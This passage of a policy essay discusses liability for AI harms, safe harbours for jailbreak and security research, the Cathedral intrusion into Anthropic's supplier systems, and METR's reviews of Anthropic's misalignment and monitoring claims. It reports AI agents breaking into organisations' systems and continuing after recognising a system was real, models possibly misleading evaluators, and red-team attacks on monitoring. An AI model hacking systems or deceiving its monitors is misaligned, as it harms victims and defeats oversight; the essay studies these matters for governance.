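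For the worst harms, a developer's liability could exceed its assets. A developer that would go bankrupt after causing $50 billion of damage has no further financial reason to avoid causing $500 billion. This weakens Ohm's proposal most in the cases it is meant for, such as the failure of a power grid. Compulsory insurance would help, partly because an insurer would want to inspect the test environment before covering it, but the amount insurers can pay is also limited.

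Outside evaluators would run out of money much sooner. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer quoted by The Next Web, expects the company that operates an AI testing tool to be fully liable for what goes wrong, even when another company supplied the model. He warned that suing the supplier afterwards rarely works, because contracts disclaim the supplier's responsibility. A non-profit that tests a developer's most dangerous model could therefore have to pay for all the damage if the model escaped. If Congress wants both strict liability and independent testing, it should probably make the developer pay first and let the developer recover the money from a careless evaluator.

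Undetected intrusions are the hardest problem. If an average intrusion costs its victim $1 million and victims trace one in five to the developer, the developer pays an average of $200,000 per intrusion and has no financial reason to spend more than that on preventing one. Courts could multiply damages by five, but they would need to know how many intrusions had gone untraced. Senator Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on Hawley's subcommittee, worried at the hearing that many incidents may never become public. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into found out only because Anthropic told them.

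Strict liability would make such honesty expensive, since every old transcript a developer searches might produce another claim. Congress would need to pair it with a duty to report intrusions to their victims, and penalize concealing one much more heavily than admitting it. Someone would also need to be able to check the reports. Xinhua's account of the state's complaint contrasts the 80 incidents with the mere 27 that OpenAI had disclosed publicly. The California Attorney General had subpoenaed the company for details and alleges that it sent little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

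## Uninvited testing of AI companies and proposals for a safe harbour

On 26 October 2026, the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Four former staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, had founded Cathedral a few months earlier. The agents didn't attack Claude itself. According to Chowdhary's *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (2026), the entry point was ordinary sales, staffing and IT software that Anthropic gets from other companies.

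Anthropic had not hired Cathedral, but like many technology companies, it publishes an open offer to researchers who look for flaws in its systems and report them. The terms of that offer determine whether Cathedral had permission.

### What Cathedral and Anthropic dispute

The fullest account comes from 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese retelling of a Washington Post story based on Cathedral's draft report. Cathedral wrote that its agents had reached meeting records, salary and job-offer details, and Slack messages about advanced AI models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems, which held basic user account records and business contact details for some customers and partners. It said Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations with Claude or the company's AI code or model weights.

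The companies disagree about how much the findings matter. In its draft, Cathedral called them a wake-up call for American companies, because weaknesses in everyday business software could endanger even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic accused it of exaggerating the implications for national security. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the coding company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Post's invitation and thought the problem was real. He considered supplier software a hard problem for everyone, but thought Anthropic could have handled it better.

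The 12-hour figure may leave out earlier failed attempts. Anthropic said that Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*. Cathedral may have started counting only when it changed targets. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

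Chowdhary reports that the test took place under Anthropic's authorised disclosure programme. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had not fully followed the bug-bounty rules (the conditions under which a company pays for reports of flaws) and had not disclosed everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with good practice, and had told the suppliers about the flaws.

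### What Anthropic's rules permit

Press accounts mention both a disclosure programme and a bug bounty, and it matters which one Cathedral relied on. A February 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes systems that a third party owns, operates or controls, "even where under an Anthropic domain". If that version still applied in October, it did not permit Cathedral to enter a supplier's system.

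The bounty rules that Anthropic published in May 2026 are less clear. They lack the sentence about third parties, though they refer throughout to testing "Anthropic's systems". They also offer $100, at Anthropic's discretion, for some flaws that other companies end up fixing. Anthropic evidently expects some reports about other companies' software, but the offer does not give researchers permission to break into those companies' servers.

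Under both documents, testers may exploit a flaw only as far as necessary to prove it exists, and must not access the content of communications except inadvertently. Cathedral's defence that it took the minimum addresses the first condition but not the second, since Slack messages and meeting transcripts are plainly communications. It might still argue that its agents opened them by accident. Testers must also wait for Anthropic's written confirmation before giving details to a third party. Cathedral's report reached a newspaper and, according to 凤凰网, circulated inside the government, so it would have needed that confirmation first.

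Based on the published facts, Anthropic has the stronger argument about its rules. But it wrote those rules and reserves "final and sole discretion" over whether a tester acted in good faith, and a company is not the best judge of people whose intrusion has just embarrassed it.

### Testing a network and testing a model

A researcher can look for flaws in AI products without entering anyone's network. In November 2026 the security company Alt Security announced dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting AI assistants to other systems. According to *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026), the researchers ran controlled experiments and reported no breach of Anthropic's own computers. Their main difficulty was getting the flaws fixed, as many of those they had disclosed privately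 were still unpatched.

Commercial AI models are harder to test this way because most run only on the developer's servers. A researcher has to open an account and type prompts like any customer. The legal risks are quite different from those of breaking into a network.

| What the tester does | Hacking law | Copyright law's ban on bypassing locks | Terms of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks into the developer's or a supplier's network | Applies directly | May apply if the tester defeats a lock on software | Secondary |
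| Coaxes a hosted model past its safeguards from an ordinary account | Doubtful | Doubtful | Apply directly; the developer can suspend the account |
| Tests a downloaded model on the tester's own computer | Little risk | Little risk unless the files are locked | The licence applies, but there is no account to suspend |

A customer with a valid account has permission to send prompts, so under *Van Buren* an unwelcome prompt probably doesn't violate the federal hacking statute. A developer could argue that a filter is a second barrier to access and that tricking it counts as bypassing it. OpenAI made a similar argument when the New York Times sued it over copyright, seeking to dismiss claims by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024).

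A researcher whom the developer has banned faces greater legal risk. Facebook's order to stay out was decisive in *Power Ventures*, so a researcher who opens a second account after a ban may be committing a hacking offence as well as breaching a contract.

Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of the research that had exposed flaws in these companies' models. They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Midjourney and a smaller developer, Inflection, had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures. Lost subscriptions can quickly cost such a researcher hundreds of dollars, and blanket bans on the researcher's payment cards and email addresses make it harder to open a new account.

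This evidence comes largely from the experience of the researchers and their colleagues, and the researchers acknowledged that it leaves out people who were too afraid to start testing. They also found that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. But threats can change behaviour even when companies seldom carry them out. Some researchers chose milder subjects or shared their findings only with friends, which kept the most serious flaws out of public view.

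### The 2024 copyright decision

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people from bypassing a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, even if they copy nothing. A company can sue over a violation, and a wilful violation for commercial gain can be a crime. The law could apply to a professional tester who bypasses the encryption on a model's files.

The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. An existing exemption covers good-faith security research on a device the researcher has lawfully acquired, or on another person's system with the owner's authorisation. It is of limited use for a hosted model, because the researcher still needs the developer's consent. It also does not expressly cover research into bias, which is not a security flaw in the usual sense. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for a new exemption for research into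 bias in generative AI, and the proposal grew to include other harmful outputs.

The Librarian of Congress refused the proposed exemption from section 1201 in October 2024, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. The Register concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms, not from section 1201, so an exemption wouldn't solve them.

The decision went against researchers, but its reasoning is mostly right, because an exemption from copyright law can't make a company reopen an account. It is also somewhat reassuring for people who test models only by typing prompts, since the Register did not see section 1201 as their main obstacle. Researchers who have to bypass a technical access control still have no special protection, but they can ask for an exemption again in the round due in 2027.

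### The legal and technical promises

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises of their own, one against lawsuits and one against suspensions.

Under the legal promise, a developer would treat good-faith research as authorised under the hacking statute. It would also give up any claim under section 1201 and waive the terms of service that forbid the research. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the research was in good faith.

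In return, researchers would test only systems in scope, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A researcher who came across private data would have to stop, report it and delete any copies. Longpre and colleagues considered the most important condition to be that someone other than the company could decide whether the researcher had complied. They criticised Meta and Anthropic for keeping that decision to themselves.

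The technical promise is harder to keep, because a developer's automatic defences can't easily distinguish a researcher from a criminal typing the same prompt. Longpre and colleagues suggested two solutions:

- Universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance and give them access keys that the developer can trace. The approving organisation answers for any misuse.
- The developer suspends suspicious accounts as usual but offers a transparent appeal, preferably with independent reviewers, and restores the accounts of genuine researchers.

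A developer could reasonably offer researchers both advance approval and an appeals process. Advance approval protects work in progress but could exclude researchers without the right connections. Appeals are open to everyone, but a researcher may lose weeks of work waiting for a decision.

Neither promise protects a researcher from prosecution, because a company cannot waive the criminal law. Asking an image generator for illegal pictures, for example, can itself be a crime.

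### What companies have adopted

After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI expanded its existing legal promise to include research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. Longpre and colleagues still found it unclear which activities the promise covered.

In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug-bounty programmes for other companies, introduced the nearest thing to an industry standard. It already had a template safe-harbour promise for ordinary security research, and it added one for AI research that covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that companies adopting it agree not to sue researchers, to grant them limited exemptions from terms of service, and to support them if third parties bring claims. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said that the Justice Department's policy on good-faith research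 "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

HackerOne follows Longpre and colleagues on the main point, advising that a company should not decide by itself whether a researcher acted in good faith. If the two sides disagree, they should look to common best practice. HackerOne also advises against withdrawing protection retroactively. However, adopting the promise doesn't add any systems to its scope, so a company can welcome AI research in general while excluding its most important model.

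The leading developers have kept more control. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI selects members of its red-teaming network by application and commissions their work, which for some takes as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's bounty rules from May exclude jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards), though the company welcomes reports of them by email. It also has a public form for reporting jailbreaks that consistently extract information about biological threats. Its separate programme for paid safeguard testing requires an application and a non-disclosure agreement, according to its support site.

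These arrangements help Anthropic find flaws, but they are less help to a researcher who wants to publish an unwelcome result. In its bounty rules, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against testers whom it judges itself to have acted in good faith, but it makes no promise about suspending their accounts. This is close to the position that Longpre and colleagues criticised in 2024.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about safe harbours. As part of a wider plan for outside audits, they recommend targeted protection for good-faith research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established best practices. They also want to avoid a "liability gap", in which an injured party has nobody to sue. For example, if a safe harbour released testers from every claim and an agent under test wiped a hospital's records, the hospital could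 not recover its losses from the tester, and the developer could deny liability because it had not run the test. A developer that promises to give up only its own claims avoids this problem, because the hospital can still sue the tester.

### Hacking law outside the United States

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is stricter than American practice in one respect. Under the Act, knowingly accessing a computer without authorisation is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, and a good motive is no defence. Prosecutors can decline to pursue a case that is not in the public interest, but a researcher can't count on that. Security companies have campaigned for years for a statutory defence, and the Home Office began a review of the Act in 2021. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a defence for researchers who find and report flaws,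 provided they met certain safeguards.

European Union law largely leaves member states to decide whether to protect uninvited testers from prosecution. A 2013 directive requires them to criminalise intentional access "without right" that breaches a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. The NIS2 directive of 2022 requires each state to name a body to coordinate reports of flaws, and its non-binding preamble encourages states to adopt guidelines against prosecuting researchers. The Netherlands relies on a policy for prosecutors, while Belgium and Portugal have changed their laws.

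Belgium has protected security researchers since 2023, even when the system's owner never invited tests. To qualify, researchers must not intend harm, must do only what is necessary and proportionate, and must report any flaw quickly to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre. They may publish it only with the centre's consent.

Portugal added a similar exemption in December 2025. Researchers may not seek financial gain beyond their normal professional pay, and the law rules out phishing, malware and denial-of-service attacks. Once the flaw is fixed, researchers have ten days to delete the data they obtained.

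Both laws have an important advantage over a company's promise, because a public body receives the report and the company doesn't get to define good faith. But they would not excuse everything. For example, a tester who entered a supplier's system and read another company's salary records would have trouble showing in either country that this was necessary.

They also do not stop a developer from suspending an account. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further on this point. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against the independent evaluators they give access to, as long as the evaluators follow stated conditions.

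### Objections to a safe harbour

Critics worry that an attacker who is caught could claim the protection of a safe harbour by pretending to have been doing research. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what the person actually did, which a court could examine afterwards. Someone who kept stolen data or demanded money would not be protected.

That reply works better for lawsuits than for a security team watching an intrusion, which has to decide within minutes whether to treat the intruder as hostile. Anthropic's bounty rules partly solve this by requiring testers to use a HackerOne email address for any accounts they create and to mark their web traffic with their HackerOne name. A criminal could copy the marking, but the team can check it with the named tester.

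Companies can abuse the arrangement too. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers, and Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug-bounty programme to keep quiet. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime. HackerOne points out that a clear statement of authorisation may help distinguish research from a reportable data breach under some privacy laws. This also gives a company that wants to avoid reporting a breach a reason to call a theft "research" after the fact. A safe harbour should therefore cover only testing that was authorised beforehand.

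Personal data raises a further difficulty because the people whose data a tester sees haven't agreed to the testing. Anthropic can decide not to sue over the business contacts and account records in the systems that Cathedral entered, but it can't waive the rights of the people listed there. The usual answer is to require researchers to stop and report as soon as they find such data.

Human researchers can follow that rule fairly easily, but AI agents may open hundreds of files before anyone checks what they are doing. In the July incidents, some agents carried on after recognising that a system was real. A safe harbour for agents should probably require live monitoring and a limit on how much the agent can download. Neither the 2024 proposal nor Anthropic's bounty rules include such a requirement.

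Longpre and colleagues expect the benefits of wider testing to outweigh the added risk of misuse, but concede that this needs more evidence. The case for protection is strongest for people who test a model through an ordinary account, because they rarely access anyone else's data and criminals can already enter the same prompts without a safe harbour. The case is weaker for uninvited entry into a network, where even an honest tester can do serious damage.

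### Whether a developer can speak for its suppliers

A developer can authorise testing only of what it controls, and for bought software that depends on where the software runs. If Anthropic installs a supplier's program on its own machines, it can let a tester into those machines, although the software licence may restrict reverse engineering. If the program runs on the supplier's servers, as much business software does, Anthropic can perhaps let a tester log in to its account and check whether the settings are too permissive. It can't authorise an attack on a flaw in the supplier's code, especially when the same servers hold other customers' data.

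Cathedral seems to have been closer to the second situation. By its own account it exploited flaws in the suppliers' software, and Anthropic switched the affected products off until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws. Even a complete waiver from Anthropic would not have stopped a supplier from suing. HackerOne's promise for AI research has the same limit because it covers only systems the adopting company owns or controls.

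Anthropic accepts this principle when it looks for flaws in other people's products. Its rules for reporting vulnerabilities found by its AI tools cover closed-source software only where it has obtained authorisation.

But never testing suppliers' systems without their consent leaves a large gap in the testing. Attackers look for the weakest way in, and a tester who had to stop at the edge of Anthropic's own systems would have missed the route that Cathedral found. Telling the suppliers afterwards, as Cathedral says it did, lets them fix the flaw but is not the same as having their permission.

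The practical solution is for AI developers to get their suppliers' consent in advance, through contracts. Large cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft already publish rules under which customers may test the systems they rent. An AI developer could ask each supplier of sensitive software to accept good-faith testers on similar terms, preferably on a separate copy without other customers' data, and list the suppliers that agree. Developers that spend heavily on software have some power to insist. If a supplier refuses, the tester can still report a suspected flaw to both the supplier and the developer, but must leave them to prove that it can be exploited.

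## Voluntary outside review in practice

Researchers who test AI companies uninvited choose their own questions, but they can examine only what they can reach from outside. Evaluators invited by a developer can read internal documents and interview staff, but the developer largely sets the terms. The best-documented example is from the autumn of 2026, when METR, the non-profit that also reviewed the Hugging Face intrusion, assessed Anthropic's safety claims.

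### What METR reviewed

Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports, in which it makes its case for how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. The August 2026 edition has 186 pages and covers February to July, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR reviewed two sections, one on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and one on automated research, in which AI speeds up AI development.

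The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports its conclusion with eight claims, including that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would be at least somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if misalignment did occur. A reviewer can therefore accept the conclusion while rejecting part of the support for it, as METR did.

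METR had more access for the second review than for the first. The first relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as "relatively lightweight". For the second, METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that they still did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

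| | Misalignment review, 20 October | Research assessment, 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Internal version of the Risk Report | Internal version of the Risk Report, company data and interviews |
| Effort | Three authors | About two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks |
| Anthropic's power over the text | Could veto it or redact any part | Could redact any non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

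### Agreement about the risk, criticism of the evidence

Anthropic had already raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low as of July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training (training meant to give a model the right aims). They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that a higher risk would have shown up.

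This result is much less reassuring than the word "low" suggests, because an assurance based on limited capabilities gets weaker with each new model, while strong safeguards might continue to work. The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. Someone who read only the public version would have been too optimistic about the monitoring and had no way to know it.

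For the November assessment, METR measured how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. It used an index that Anthropic had adapted from one by the research group Epoch AI, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, so the last year brought roughly two years of progress at the earlier pace.

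The estimate is quite uncertain. Bot Mutiny gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other analyses of the benchmarks gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR settled on "around twice" but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI's contribution to the research explained about 80% of the current speed-up. AP (2026) reported simply that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. However, the estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how far it applies to other work.

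METR's access also revealed a difference between what Anthropic wrote publicly and privately. Anthropic's public report in August described AI's speed-up of its research as significant but less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and conceded that the true figure could plausibly be higher. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public wording was defensible, since the company thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it obscured how close that estimate was to two.

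Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, but cited its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress rather than anything current models had done. The timing suggests that METR had some influence, but doesn't prove it.

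### What METR could and could not do

METR can contradict a developer in public and had done so before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February claim that the risk from automated research was very low, and found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. One objection was that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in an internal survey as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion, based on its own tests and the absence of reports that the model had automated research in any key field. When Anthropic planned corrections, METR published an updated review beside the original and advised readers to use the original. If METR had not made both versions public, readers might never have learned why the corrections were needed.

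METR cannot make a developer show it anything. Midway through the November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on the subject and could only tell readers that the check had been dropped. The loss was significant because how a company allocates its resources is one of the better tests of its stated priorities.

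METR also has no power to delay a release. Anthropic decides when to release its models, though a critical review may embarrass a company into waiting. According to its list of publications, METR published its verdict on the July models' misalignment on 20 October, four weeks after its summary of pre-release tests of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

The November redactions are the clearest limit on voluntary review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on anything Anthropic had removed. It also lists the kinds of evidence missing, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it withheld confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. That is a respectable reason, since a rival could learn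 from such figures which research to copy, but it is also convenient for a company in a commercial race, and nobody outside Anthropic could overrule it. METR conceded that the public had to rely on METR's own judgement more than would be ideal.

### Five parts of independence

Anthropic has its own definition of an independent evaluator. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. That is a sensible start, but an evaluator with no financial stake can still be under a developer's control. It helps to separate five questions:

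- Selection: who chooses the evaluator, and who can dismiss it?
- Payment: who funds the work, and does the evaluator need the developer's future business?
- Access: can the evaluator see what it asks for, or only what the developer offers?
- Publication: who decides what the public may read?
- Staff ties: do the evaluators have friends, former colleagues or possible future employers at the developer?

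METR does worst on selection because Anthropic chose it and can end the arrangement. In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't choose or dismiss its supervisors. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) also questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Anthropic has since signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, but a company can keep that pledge and still replace an evaluator it dislikes.

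METR's position on payment is much stronger. It took no money from Anthropic for the November work, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. Donors pay its staff, so if the partnership with Anthropic ended, METR would lose access and influence but not income.

In September, Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Its fee and its reliance on Claude Code are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own definition of independence.

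Access and publication have both improved, at least on paper. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access comparable to an employee's. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Jurkovic and colleagues had worked under the older terms, which included a veto that Anthropic never used. Even an unused veto can influence a reviewer, so removing it is a real gain. However, Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. The November redactions also show that a developer can keep the most useful evidence from the public without a veto.

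### Friends, offices and shared beliefs

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges credits METR for disclosing this but thinks it understated the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at a company would generally have to stay off its audit, and Gyges suspects METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic under the same rule.

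One member of METR's team for the November assessment had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this to readers and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. This was a reasonable way to handle one case, but it can't remove the general incentive, because AI companies want to hire people who evaluate models well and usually offer them more money.

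Some critics make the broader charge that evaluators are too close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good. Many of its members consider advanced AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity, and people from the movement work both at AI developers and at the non-profits that check them. The charge is harder to assess than a financial conflict because shared beliefs could bias a reviewer in either direction. A reviewer who thinks AI may kill everyone has a reason to find danger, but also has a reason to protect Anthropic if they think it is the most responsible AI developer.

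The evaluators' published work is their best evidence that they haven't been captured. METR has called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, disclosed that Anthropic dropped a check, and objected to redactions while acknowledging that such criticism could lose it future access. But in May, October and November METR also accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the overall risk was low or very low. Although those conclusions may well have been right, they mean that nobody has yet seen METR tell Anthropic that a model is too dangerous.

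*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) proposes instead to make everyone depend less on the evaluator's judgement. Cotra thinks the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies don't make standard claims that an outsider can prove false, and good results on alignment benchmarks may only show that training taught the model to do well on those benchmarks. If the evidence were public, researchers with different friends and beliefs could examine it and argue about the methods. This is persuasive for evidence about safety, but it works less well for evidence that would help a competitor or a criminal, which somebody still has to examine in private.

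### Levels of assurance and an auditor of auditors

The most detailed plan for private review is the January 2026 paper on frontier AI auditing by Brundage and colleagues. They want auditors to check a developer's claims against non-public evidence and to examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Auditors would also state how much confidence each audit deserves, using a scale of four AI Assurance Levels.

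| Level | What it offers | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice; relies heavily on what the company provides and mostly concerns a particular system | Baseline for frontier AI in general |
| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of the whole company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted and broader coverage | Not yet feasible; needs research and pilots |
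| 4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible; needs research and pilots |

A scale like this would have made METR's two reviews easier to interpret. The October review relied only on a company document, so it belongs at or below the first level. The November assessment used interviews and internal data, which moved it some way towards the second level, but neither review came near the fourth. After its first review of an Anthropic report, in October 2025, METR acknowledged that its practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game the process. Anthropic had supplied unredacted drafts, written answers and interviews with staff for that review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so even generous access did not remove this weakness.

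Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors access to the inner workings of models, training processes, governance records, staff and the allocation of computing power. Anthropic dropped the check on the allocation of computing power. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or an AI system could summarise material that nobody outside may see. The second method needs some caution, since METR had to worry that a model it used to read OpenAI's transcripts had misled it.

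To address redaction, they propose giving the public a summary or redacted version, and giving the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, regulators. The public still would not have seen Anthropic's figures, but an official could have checked whether the redactions were justified. They also want conclusions to expire when the assumptions behind them stop being true. METR's October finding rested mainly on limited capability, so its expiry could be tied to capability.

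To protect independence, they propose compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people moving between auditors and developers. A cooling-off rule would have covered METR's job offer. It would also discourage some good people from becoming auditors, because they would have to give up the best-paid jobs in their field for a time.

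To enforce such rules, Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, to inspect the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. The AI version would be a non-profit that writes standards, subject to final government approval, and can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could punish an evaluator for being too lenient with a client, but could not by itself force a developer to give auditors access. Brundage and colleagues hope that insurers and government buyers will supply much of that pressure.

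The paper has its own conflict of interest, because several of its authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could gain work or influence from its proposals. The proposals may still be right, but people who would not do the audits should have a large say in the standards.

### A clearinghouse to choose and fund auditors

A well-known weakness of the accounting model is that companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. To address this, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes that Congress create a federal clearinghouse. It would oversee auditing firms, accredit them against minimum standards, provide steady funding for new ones, and assign auditors to audits.

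If Anthropic wanted an outside audit of its monitoring under such a scheme, it would pay a fee to the clearinghouse, which would choose an accredited firm with the right skills and no conflict of interest. Because the firm's next job would depend on the clearinghouse rather than on Anthropic, it could write a harsh report without losing work, and Anthropic could not replace it with a friendlier firm.

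However, the fee is opt-in, so a developer that expects a bad result can stay out, and those that join may be the ones that least need oversight. Anthropic's stated preference for pooled funding suggests that at least one company might join, but getting the rest to join would require a legal duty or strong pressure from customers.

The clearinghouse could also be subject to political influence. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, so private auditors should do more of the technical work. But the federal government would create the clearinghouse, and whoever controls it would decide which auditors inspect which companies. An administration could use those assignments to help or harm particular developers. Choosing at random among qualified firms would reduce this risk, if there were enough of them.

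### How many evaluators there are

Nobody accredits AI evaluators, so there is no reliable count of qualified ones, but Anthropic's list gives some idea of how small the field is. In October the company named METR, Accenture and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and said it was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

METR's work is spread across much of the industry. It lists past partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, works with the UK AI Security Institute, and gives technical help to the European AI Office. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents used inside four of those companies in a single month. Its tests of internal monitoring are smaller. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system in the spring, and one person from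 METR and one from Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new weaknesses, so even one or two skilled people can be useful.

Qualified people are currently a tighter constraint than money. In late 2025, METR (2025) estimated that it would need about $5 million in 2026 for each of three main lines of work. By August 2026 it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, about seven times the annual budget of the US government's testing centre. The November assessment took a little over half a person-year of work, which METR could afford to repeat many times. But placing six people permanently inside each of the five companies it has worked with would require 30 people who understand frontier models well enough to notice what a company had left out.

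Accenture could supply far more staff. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or at least $200 million a year on average. If those plans hold, evaluators that developers pay will soon have much larger budgets than those that refuse developers' money. A pooled fund would then matter more, because without one the independent non-profits would be a small part of the field.

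Evaluators with deep access also have to protect what they learn. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a METR access key for public models and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Developers can fairly cite such incidents when they limit access, and a newly founded auditor would probably find it harder to reassure them.

Recruiting more people won't settle what they should measure, though. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found many open questions about the field's science and independence just as Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their use of outside evaluators. California and dozens of countries nevertheless want compulsory AI audits, according to News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), while lawmakers are still learning what evaluation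 involves.

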